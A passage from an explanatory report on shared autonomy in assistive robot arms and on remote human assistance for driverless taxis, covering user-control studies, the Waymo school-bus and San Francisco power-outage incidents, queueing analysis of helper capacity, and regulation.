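The weight α runs from 0 (full user control) to 1 (full software control). *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) still gives this as a common formula.

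In many systems, α depends on how confident the software is about the user's goal. Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, calculate a confidence c for every object the user might be reaching for:

c = w₁ · (u_h · u_r) + w₂ · e^(−d)

The first term is large when the user's command points in the same direction as the command that would move the arm to that object. The second is large when the distance d between the gripper and the object is small. The designer chooses w₁ and w₂ for the task. The software helps with whichever object has the highest confidence.

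Three settings turn confidence into a weight. Below a confidence of θ₁ the software does nothing, above θ₂ it gives its maximum help θ₃, and in between the weight rises in a straight line:

α = θ₃ · (c − θ₁) / (θ₂ − θ₁)

Suppose θ₁ is 0.3, θ₂ is 0.8 and θ₃ is 0.6. At a confidence of 0.55, α is 0.3. If the user pushes left towards a box at 10 centimetres per second and the software pushes right towards a mug at the same speed, the arm moves left at 7 − 3 = 4 centimetres per second. If the confidence rises above 0.8, α becomes 0.6 and the arm moves right at 2 centimetres per second, away from the box. The confidence could rise this far if the gripper passes close to the mug on its way to the box and the designer has given closeness a large weight.

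The method therefore assumes that the user wants one of the objects on the software's list and that their movements show which one. Better prediction can reduce mistakes about what the user wants. But the formula also assumes that people want to steer less once the software has identified their target, and better prediction doesn't affect whether they do.

### Users who set the amount of help

Gopinath and colleagues let users decide how much help they wanted. Seventeen people took part, four with spinal cord injuries and 13 without. They used a joystick to move an assistive arm into position to grasp a mug or box, and into position to scoop from one of two bowls. The joystick could not control every direction at once, so people had to switch between two or four control modes.

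Each person first tried steering without help and with three preset amounts of help. They then asked for changes in words such as "more" or "little less", and an experimenter adjusted the three θ settings. This took about ten minutes on average. Because the users did the optimising, the designer never had to write down what they were trying to optimise.

Gopinath and colleagues conclude that users were not always optimising for performance. The 17 people chose a setting for each of two tasks, making 34 choices. In seven cases the chosen setting was slower than the maximum preset by at least one standard error, and in 14 it needed more mode switches.

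Those counts are weak evidence because each average came from only three trials. Even if the two settings were equally fast, chance would make the chosen one look that much slower in roughly a fifth of cases, or about seven of 34. If both settings needed the same number of mode switches, the chosen one could also easily look worse in 14 cases by chance.

The changes people made between the two tasks are more convincing. They started the second task with the setting they had chosen for the first and could change it again. The uninjured people reduced the amount of help (p = 0.006), although their performance got worse. The people with spinal cord injuries increased it (p = 0.02), and became faster and switched modes less. Testing the arm only on uninjured people would have misled a designer about how its intended users adjust it.

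Gopinath and colleagues also report that customisation removed the statistically significant difference in speed between injured and uninjured participants, and they call this result equivalence. With only four injured participants, a real difference could easily fail to reach significance (here p = 0.096). The gap narrowed partly because uninjured participants chose settings that slowed them down.

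### Helping before the goal is clear

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) addresses two weaknesses of blending. First, two sensible commands can combine into a bad one. If the user steers to the left of a glass and the software steers to the right, the blended command may send the arm straight into it. Second, the software gives no help until it is confident about the user's goal, which may be too late to be useful.

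Their method treats the goal as a hidden part of a partially observable Markov decision process. The software keeps a probability for every possible goal and updates it with Bayes' rule whenever the user moves the joystick:

P(goal | inputs) ∝ P(inputs | goal) · P(goal)

The software treats a user's input as evidence for a goal if the input would be an efficient way to reach it. It ignores its own contribution to the movement. Otherwise it could move the arm towards a likely goal, count that movement as evidence, and become more confident without learning anything new from the user.

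It then chooses the movement a with the lowest expected cost across all goals:

minimise over a: Σ P(g) · Q_g(x, u, a)

Here Q_g is the cost of finishing the task if the goal is g, given the arm's position x and the user's command u. Solving the full problem would take too much computation, so Javdani and colleagues use *hindsight optimisation*, which assumes that the true goal will be known at the next moment. The software therefore never moves the arm just to get information about the user's goal. This is reasonable because the user keeps giving inputs anyway.

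Suppose there are two marshmallows on a plate and the user's first push is four times as likely if they want the left one. If they were equally likely to want either before the push, there is now an 80 per cent chance that they want the left one and a 20 per cent chance that they want the right. Moving left might save three seconds if the guess is right and lose three if it is wrong, an average saving of 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8 seconds. Turning the fork to point down might save six seconds whichever marshmallow the user wants, so the software does that first. It would turn the fork first even if the chances were 50 per cent each, when a blending system would still be waiting.

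Javdani and colleagues first compared their method with blending in a simple grasping task, using ten people experienced in robotics. Their method was faster (p = 0.006) and needed less joystick movement (p = 0.021), and participants noticed that it was faster. But they felt less in control (p = 0.007). Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (strong preference for blending) to 7 (strong preference for the new method), with 4 meaning no preference. This leaning towards blending was not statistically significant. One participant said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own".

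The next experiment used a harder task, spearing a chosen bite of food with a fork on an assistive arm. Javdani and colleagues analysed data from 22 able-bodied people who had tried four kinds of control:

- Direct control was no faster or slower than blending, to a statistically significant degree.
- Blending helped for only 31 per cent of the time, and took 29 seconds on average to reach the confidence it needed to start.
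- The new method was faster than both (p < 0.001) and succeeded more often.
- Full autonomy was the fastest, but it chose the bite itself.

People again felt less in control as the software did more, but this time they ranked the new method above blending (p = 0.006). Their comments suggest the timing of the help mattered, because the hardest part was turning the fork at the start, before blending began to help.

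They also tended to prefer direct control to full autonomy, though the difference was not significant. This comparison is weak evidence of how much people value steering, because the autonomous robot had no information about what they wanted to eat. One person complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". A robot that let users choose each bite and then did everything else might have ranked higher.

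### Skills and aims

An operator model can be accurate about a person's skill, which determines how long each way of doing the task takes and how often it fails. The same model can still be wrong about the person's aims, meaning which result they want and what they would give up to do part of the work themselves.

Suppose an arm takes 60 seconds under direct control, 45 with equal blending and 40 with full autonomy. Let λ be the number of seconds a person would give up to have full control instead of none. If losing control matters in proportion to the weight α, the cost of each setting to that person is

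time + λ · α

| Setting | Time | Cost if λ = 0 | Cost if λ = 20 | Cost if λ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control (α = 0) | 60 s | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Equal blending (α = 0.5) | 45 s | 45 | 55 | 65 |
| Full autonomy (α = 1) | 40 s | 40 | 60 | 80 |

The best setting is full autonomy for the first person, blending for the second and direct control for the third, although all three are equally skilled. A designer who assumes that λ is zero would give everyone full autonomy. Measuring the times more accurately would not reveal this mistake, whereas better measurements could have corrected the planner's error in the disinfection trial, which was about skill. λ can be negative for someone in pain who would accept a slower arm if they had to do nothing.

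This account also fits the mixed results better than a general rule that users want control. In the spinal cord study, the two groups ended with similar times, so giving up control saved users effort but not time. In the grasping experiment, direct control was fairly easy, and people leaned towards the method that left them more control. The feeding experiment involved a harder task, and participants preferred more help. But the two experiments by Javdani and colleagues used different robots, controls and kinds of participants, so difficulty may not be the only explanation.

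Users' aims can also change with the occasion. Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, tested a feeding robot with ten people who had mobility impairments. When they ate alone, they preferred to control it by voice. When they ate with somebody else, they rated control through a web page on a tablet higher than they had when alone. Their ability to speak had not changed, but talking to a robot may be less welcome during a conversation.

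The same people tried versions of the robot that made more or fewer decisions on its own. In the least autonomous version, the person chose how the fork should pick up the food, how it should approach their mouth and when. Other versions automated one of these choices. The participants had no clear preference for the more autonomous versions, even though those required less of them.

Ten people are too few to show that users had no preference between the versions. The robot did all the moving in every version, so the versions differed in who made the decisions, not in who steered. But choosing when the fork approaches may be one of the most important decisions to leave to a person who depends on others to eat.

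### Do preferences change with practice and trust?

People may resist automation only until they get used to it, as some participants in the grasping experiment suggested. One disliked the new method at first but came to prefer it slightly after learning how it behaved, and thought more experience might strengthen the preference. The people who liked the method also used it differently. They let the arm do most of the work and nudged it towards the right object, whereas people who preferred blending often pushed against it.

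Practice can also make autonomy less appealing. The manual group in the spinal cord study became much faster over three weeks, which reduced the advantage of autonomy. Gopinath's uninjured participants asked for less help in the second task than in the first, while the injured ones asked for more. A designer therefore can't assume that a reluctant user will eventually accept more autonomy.

In the spinal cord study, people in the autonomous group who had needed more clicks were much less satisfied (r = −0.90). In the manual group, the link was weak (r = −0.30). Kim and colleagues infer that people are less tolerant of a robot's poor performance than of their own. Another explanation is that manual steering always takes many clicks, whereas extra clicks in autonomous mode may mean that the arm failed.

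The feeding experiment by Javdani and colleagues had a similar result. Eight people had at least one failure under full autonomy, and five of them commented on the algorithm's failure. Nineteen had a failure under direct control, but only two of them commented on their own performance. Others blamed the system, the joystick or their view of the plate. When the user and the software shared control, people did not blame the algorithm for failures such as a badly aligned fork. Leaving people some control might therefore help them accept a robot that still makes mistakes.

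Yang and colleagues surveyed 21 adults aged 18 to 34 about household robots. Participants cared more about keeping control when a task was riskier, such as preparing a snack for a child with allergies. Their willingness to let a remote professional drive the robot depended partly on whether they trusted that person with the task. They imagined the robots after watching a video, so the survey can't show whether months of reliable service would change their minds.

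### Whom researchers study and what they measure

Researchers who record only times and errors cannot learn whether users want a different kind of help. Reinmund and colleagues reviewed 42 papers on variable autonomy published between 2010 and 2021. Most of the papers judged robots by performance, and the reviewers found no qualitative evidence about people's experiences with them, such as interviews or long-term observation. Researchers who asked whether people accepted a robot mostly used informal survey questions they had written themselves.

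The participants were also a narrow group. Of 28 experiments, 11 used students from the researchers' own universities and five used members of the research team. For another 11, it was unclear from the papers how the researchers recruited participants. Half the experiments took place in virtual environments.

The review shows that research on changing a robot's level of autonomy had developed with little knowledge of how the change feels to the person affected. It doesn't show that nobody had asked users of assistive arms what they thought, since Kim and colleagues had interviewed theirs. The review's most common subjects were rescue and military robots, and Reinmund and colleagues acknowledge that their search may have missed qualitative work that did not involve building a variable-autonomy system.

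Several of their 11 design guidelines address this problem. Researchers should decide what the robot is for before they choose how to measure it, and consider the user's well-being as well as performance. They should recruit people like the eventual users and involve them in designing the study. Evaluation should include interviews or observation alongside established questionnaires. Who may change the level of autonomy should depend on where people will use the robot. Researchers should also consider others who have to live or work with the robot, such as any relatives, care workers and doctors of an older user.

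Some later work pays more attention to users' own accounts. In 2024, Goldau, Pascher and colleagues tested a shared-control arm for people with upper-limb impairments, with 24 participants and three input devices. They relied mainly on qualitative data, partly because people's abilities differed so much that statistical comparisons would be difficult.

### Adapting help to the individual

One way to adapt an arm is to measure how well the person is controlling it. *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (2020) notes that a person's need for help can change within a day because of pain or fatigue, and over months because of rehabilitation, illness or ageing. A pilot study with eight people with spinal cord injuries and 12 without looked for measures that software could calculate while they steered and use to adjust the help. Such measures could show that someone is struggling,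 but not whether that person wants the arm to take over or would rather finish the job slowly.

Software could also try to measure how much in control people feel. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* found that the arm's help improved participants' performance, but that they felt less in control as it helped more. It proposes an indirect measure of one part of the feeling of control, which a robot could monitor and try to maintain during a task. The robot could then balance control against speed, but it would still need information about how much of one the user would give up for the other.

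*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) studies how a language model can use comments from people with paralysis, in their own words, to learn how fast they want a robot to move, how often it should notify them and how close it should come. It aims to reduce the work of answering questions for people who find speaking or typing tiring. Participants judged videos of a robot preparing a meal in a wheelchair-accessible kitchen. A hidden human operator controlled the robot's arm, so the participants' preferences were about a robot that works well, and they may want something different from one that drops things.

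*Improving through Interaction* (2026) notes that users can see a fully autonomous assistive robot as reducing their agency. It examines how the preference-learning process affects what people think of a robot that hands them objects. If a robot keeps asking questions to find the ideal setting, the questions may become a burden.

A person may not need to steer an arm to feel in control of it. Yang and colleagues asked participants to rate their sense of agency with four kinds of robot on a five-point scale. Their statistical model gives these differences from a robot that the user drives:

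| Robot | Estimated change in sense of agency |
|---|---|
| Acts alone after the user has taught it | −0.87 |
| Acts alone as the manufacturer programmed it | −1.88 |
| A remote professional drives it | −2.00 |

Both robots in the first two rows act autonomously, but users keep much more of their feeling of control with the one that follows their own instructions. The taught robot also let the user take over with a controller, which may explain part of its advantage. Still, the result suggests that designers could save users effort by letting them decide in advance how the robot should do a task, instead of making them steer it every time.

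Little is known about whether people still want the same arrangement after living with a robot. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) notes that few robot arms have been used repeatedly at home, apart from wheelchair-mounted ones such as the Kinova Jaco. It describes a longer home trial in which people controlled a mobile robot through sensors that pick up muscle signals, including signals from limbs they could no longer move. The robot did household tasks and others chosen for the individual user. Such a trial lets users find out whether help that seemed intrusive in a one-hour experiment is welcome at the end of a tiring day.

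## Driverless taxis and the people who help them remotely

An assistive arm has one user, who is there whenever it moves. When a driverless taxi's software needs a person, it contacts a remote team that serves the whole fleet, and whichever helper is free answers. A helper who is answering one car cannot answer another, so intervention planning has to consider the whole fleet.

### What helpers see and what they may decide

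In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote helpers work. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compares the helpers for Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human drivers. A helper can advise a truck about an unusual road closure, for example, but cannot steer, brake or accelerate it. If nobody answers, the truck has to make itself safe, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

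Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, describes a similar arrangement in its letter to Markey:

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request. It may do this even if it could confidently proceed.
2. Software assigns the request to a free helper who has passed a test for that kind of question.
3. The helper answers. Some questions are as simple as whether the car is empty or clean, while others involve suggesting a path around an obstacle.
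4. The car checks the advice against current conditions and uses or rejects it, and the helper returns to the pool.

While the car waits for a helper to answer, it stays in control and keeps working on the problem. Waymo reports that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before a helper answers. The helpers do not watch the cars between requests, so they cannot correct a mistake unless the car's software detects uncertainty and sends a request.

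Zoox, another robotaxi company, lets its helpers see and hear what the car's sensors pick up and see what the car plans to do next. They can assess the scene or suggest a path, but the car decides whether and how to follow the advice. The car can also pull over without a connection.

Tesla gives its helpers more control. They can change the car's path, nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards, and drive it directly as a last resort. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and cannot drive it faster than 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

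Some of the helpers' work happens outside the car's software. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported that after a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, a helper called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

### Helpers per car, and how fast they answer

Waymo (2026) reports about 70 helpers on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. About half work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. The number of cars on the road per helper is lower, because some of the 3,000 are parked or charging.

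A better measure is helper time per trip. Seventy people on duty at all times provide 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo was running about 400,000 trips a week. The average trip could therefore use at most 106 seconds of a helper's time. The true figure must be lower, since some helpers have to be free when a request arrives.

Nobody outside the companies can say how much lower the actual time is, because all seven refused to disclose how often their helpers step in, as *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Waymo was running more than half a million trips a week on surface streets alone. With the same 70 helpers, the limit would have fallen to about 85 seconds of helper time per trip.

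The companies were more open about network delay, the time a message takes to travel between car and helper. Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for helpers in the United States and 250 for those abroad. The delay at May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, is usually 100 to 140 milliseconds but can reach 500. Motional's is 300 milliseconds from the car to the helper and 80 from the helper to the car.

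Markey's office treats these delays as a serious danger and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe. That concern is stronger when Tesla's helpers control a car directly than when helpers only give advice. Waymo's helpers answer a request in "a matter of seconds" on average, and presumably spend most of that time looking at the scene and responding. Moving every helper to the United States would save about a tenth of a second each way, whereas waiting for a free helper can add minutes.

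### A wrong answer about a school bus

A remote helper can answer quickly and still be wrong. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings about an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a helper the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?"

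The helper answered "No". The car drove on and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus illegally. Nobody was hurt.

Markey's office suggests a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence might have contributed to the mistake. But the helper worked in Novi, Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain it.

The companies all assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A car can compare a suggested path with what its sensors detect and reject one that would hit a cyclist. Answers to factual questions are harder to check, because the car requests them when its own perception hasn't settled the matter.

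Asking for remote help also had little benefit here. The car had already correctly stopped, so only a wrong answer could have changed what it did, and that could have made things worse. If the bus's signals had been off, a correct answer would have saved a short wait. The planner's decision to ask therefore trades a small chance of hitting a child for a few seconds saved.

One remedy would be to require a second helper to confirm any "No" before the car moves. If each helper made this mistake 2 per cent of the time and their mistakes were independent, both would make it 0.04 per cent of the time. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice because both would see the same pictures. The check would also take more of the helpers' time.

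Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update in December 2025, a month before this incident, after earlier cases of its cars passing school buses, but the problem has continued. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November the federal road safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall was adequate.

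### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns, but may first send a helper a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars.

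In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) gives the following timeline:

- At noon, the first signals went dark. The cars coped well for several hours.
- At about 3 pm, Waymo began returning some cars to their depots because its own buildings had lost power.
- At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above normal, and helpers took longer to answer.
- At about 5.55 pm, Waymo stopped offering rides and began clearing its cars off the streets.

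Cars that asked a helper about a dark traffic signal waited for an answer with no time limit, as did the first version of Friday, the office agent. This works only as long as helpers answer within seconds.

*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the area affected by the outage at some point, and the company logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes there. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some stops had causes other than the outage, such as ordinary congestion.

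Several accounts of the event report the number of stops as the number of cars. For example, KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but there were 829 cars in the area, which stopped about twice each on average.

The cars still seriously disrupted emergency services. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold during one of those calls. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, lists at least three cars that directly hindered emergency crews. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

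At first, some experts suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connections, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo blames the backlog of requests. The timing fits its account, because the cars handled dark signals for hours and got into trouble when requests surged. Lost connections could also have contributed, since the backup batteries at phone masts run down over several hours too.

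Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This seems right if he meant that each car followed instructions that did not suit a whole fleet. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, told Axios that California loses power all the time and that this was "not an edge case".

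Waymo can now mark a region as having a power cut, which gives cars more context and reduces the number of requests. A sudden rise in questions about dark traffic signals now triggers an internal alert. The company says it has also improved staffing for major incidents, given its hotline staff more training and introduced a form of triage. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives would not say how many people it had added.

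### Twenty helpers and forty requests a minute

A team of remote helpers that is usually fast can suddenly become very slow. For example, 20 helpers who take an average of 30 seconds per request can together handle at most 40 requests a minute.

If requests arrive independently and the handling times vary at random, the Erlang C formula, which engineers developed for telephone exchanges, gives the average wait:

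average wait = C / (capacity − requests per minute)

Here C is the probability that every helper is busy when a request arrives. At 30 requests a minute, C is 16 per cent, so the average wait is 0.16 / (40 − 30) = 0.016 minutes, or about one second.

| Requests per minute | Share of capacity | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | Under 0.1 s |
| 30 | 75% | 1 s |
| 36 | 90% | 8 s |
| 44 | 110% | Keeps growing |

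When requests for help average 30 a minute, they exceed 40 in only about 3 per cent of minutes, and the helpers soon catch up. Such surges are rare because one car needing help with a parked lorry doesn't make another car across town more likely to need help with a cyclist.

During a power cut, requests no longer arrive independently. Suppose 300 cars reach traffic lights that have gone out and request confirmation in the same minute, while the rest of the fleet keeps sending 30 requests a minute. The helpers can handle 40 a minute, so the queue shrinks by only 10 a minute and takes half an hour to clear. Yet the extra 300 requests would raise the day's total of 43,200 by just 0.7 per cent, so a manager who planned staffing from daily averages would hardly notice them.

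The situation gets worse if the cars keep meeting dark signals. Suppose each of the 300 cars drives for six minutes between dark signals, and the helpers answer the ordinary requests first. They can then answer 10 confirmation requests a minute, which is enough to keep 60 cars moving, since 60 moving cars send 10 requests a minute. The other 240 stand still, and each confirmation takes about 24 minutes to arrive.

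Larger teams are more efficient but more exposed to surges in requests. With 200 helpers, a company could handle 380 requests a minute, 95 per cent of capacity, and keep the average wait at about one second. The smaller team could use only 75 per cent of its capacity with the same average wait. If the company employs just enough people to meet that target, growth cuts its spare capacity from 25 to 5 per cent. But a power cut that affects the same share of a fleet ten times as large produces ten times as many requests.

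### A good rule for one car can stall a fleet

Banik and Hovakimyan's takeover rule weighs the likely saving against the person's effort. This seems sensible for a single taxi at a traffic light that is out, but in a fleet, one car's request also delays every car waiting behind it for help.

In the example, a request occupies one of 20 helpers for 30 seconds, which sets back each car behind it by 30 / 20 = 1.5 seconds. If t is the handling time, w is the car's own wait, c is the number of helpers and n is the number of cars that will queue behind it, a request is worthwhile for the fleet when

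value of the answer ≥ w + t + n · t / c

with the value measured in seconds of delay that the answer is worth.

Suppose a helper's confirmation at a dark traffic signal is worth a 60-second wait, because it slightly reduces the risk of a crash. The first car to reach one finds a free helper, waits 30 seconds for the answer and gains the equivalent of 30 seconds. If 300 cars then join the queue for helpers, the first car's request adds 450 seconds to their combined wait. The fleet is 420 seconds worse off overall, even though the first car followed the rule that was best for itself.

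The car cannot correct this alone, because it does not know that hundreds of others are about to ask the same question. Somebody with a view of the whole fleet has to set the threshold. There are several ways to do it:

- One person can answer for everybody. If a manager marks the area as having a power cut, one decision replaces hundreds of requests. Waymo's new system does something like this.
- The car can have a time limit and a default. It might wait 20 seconds for confirmation and then either cross as at a four-way stop or pull over, depending on its confidence.
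- Helpers can answer the most harmful stops first. A car in front of a fire engine should not wait behind one that has a question about a dirty seat.
- The company can take cars off the road. Zoox monitors how busy its helpers are and, if needed, makes fewer cars available, brings in more helpers or moves requests to another centre.

The first option is best when one fact explains most of the requests. The second is riskier because it makes cars less cautious when the streets are least normal. Drivers behave erratically at dark junctions, and police officers may be directing traffic by hand. The threshold should therefore rise with load only for questions where a wrong guess does limited harm. A car that has stopped for a possible school bus should keep waiting, however long the queue is.

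Priority also depends on where the cars are. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, points out that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others. Helpers may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. If helpers answer requests in order, they could give ten cars permission to move while an eleventh blocks them all.

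### One operator and five exploration robots

For comparison, in *MOSAIC*, Oberacker, Richter and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which one person supervised five different robots as they explored an outdoor area simulating the moon and took scientific measurements.

The system turns each goal, such as exploring an area or analysing a rock, into a point on a map and assigns the points to robots according to their abilities and equipment. It has three levels of autonomy. At the highest, the robots create, share out and carry out tasks themselves. At the middle level, the operator specifies the tasks, and at the lowest, the operator drives the robots.

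One robot failed completely during the mission, but the team still completed 82.3 per cent of its tasks. Oberacker and colleagues report an "autonomy ratio" of 86 per cent and an operator workload of 78.2 per cent. They describe this workload as low, but it leaves less room than it seems to. If it means that the operator was busy for 78.2 per cent of the time, and requests arrived at random and took 30 seconds on average, the average wait would be

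0.782 / (1 − 0.782) × 30 ≈ 108 seconds

In the taxi example, 20 helpers working at 75 per cent of capacity kept cars waiting for only about a second. A single operator working at 75 per cent of capacity has no colleague to take the next request, so waits are much longer.

Exploration robots can tolerate being idle better than taxis can. An idle rover wastes time, but another robot with suitable equipment can take over its point on the map. A taxi stopped in a street has a passenger inside and can block an ambulance.

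Waymo's helpers answer questions about one car at a time, but the person supervising the exploration robots can change the level of autonomy of one robot or the whole team, and so can deal with a shared problem in one step. However, this operator has to keep track of all five robots and risks losing awareness in the way Bainbridge described. A taxi helper doesn't have to keep track of several cars, but does have to understand an unfamiliar scene within seconds.

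### Rules on remote helpers

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance, according to Markey's office. In 2023 an industry group published a voluntary guide, which treats remote assistance as advice and leaves the driving to the car. Waymo had an outside firm audit its programme against the guide in 2025.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published its findings and announced a planned bill covering where helpers work, their qualifications, network delay and reporting. A limit on network delay would not have prevented the trouble in San Francisco, where the delay came from waiting for a free helper. A more useful rule would require companies to show how quickly they can respond when a large part of the fleet needs help at once, and what the cars do if nobody responds.

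California has gone further, with motor vehicle regulations that set training requirements for remote helpers. AB 1777, a 2024 state law, gives robotaxi companies until 1 July 2026 to have a phone line that connects emergency crews to a person within 30 seconds. The 53-minute call during the power cut lasted more than 100 times as long. But the limit covers only calls from emergency crews, so a company could meet it while its cars still waited in a long queue for remote help.

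The state also requires companies to report stops of two minutes or more in which a car needs outside help to proceed. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first withheld the number of stops during the power cut. Waymo later released the number voluntarily in a filing, where it also argued that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's new rules to address. San Francisco asked the commission to make disaster planning an early priority.

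Regulators can also require the car itself to handle a situation. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they can return to freeways.
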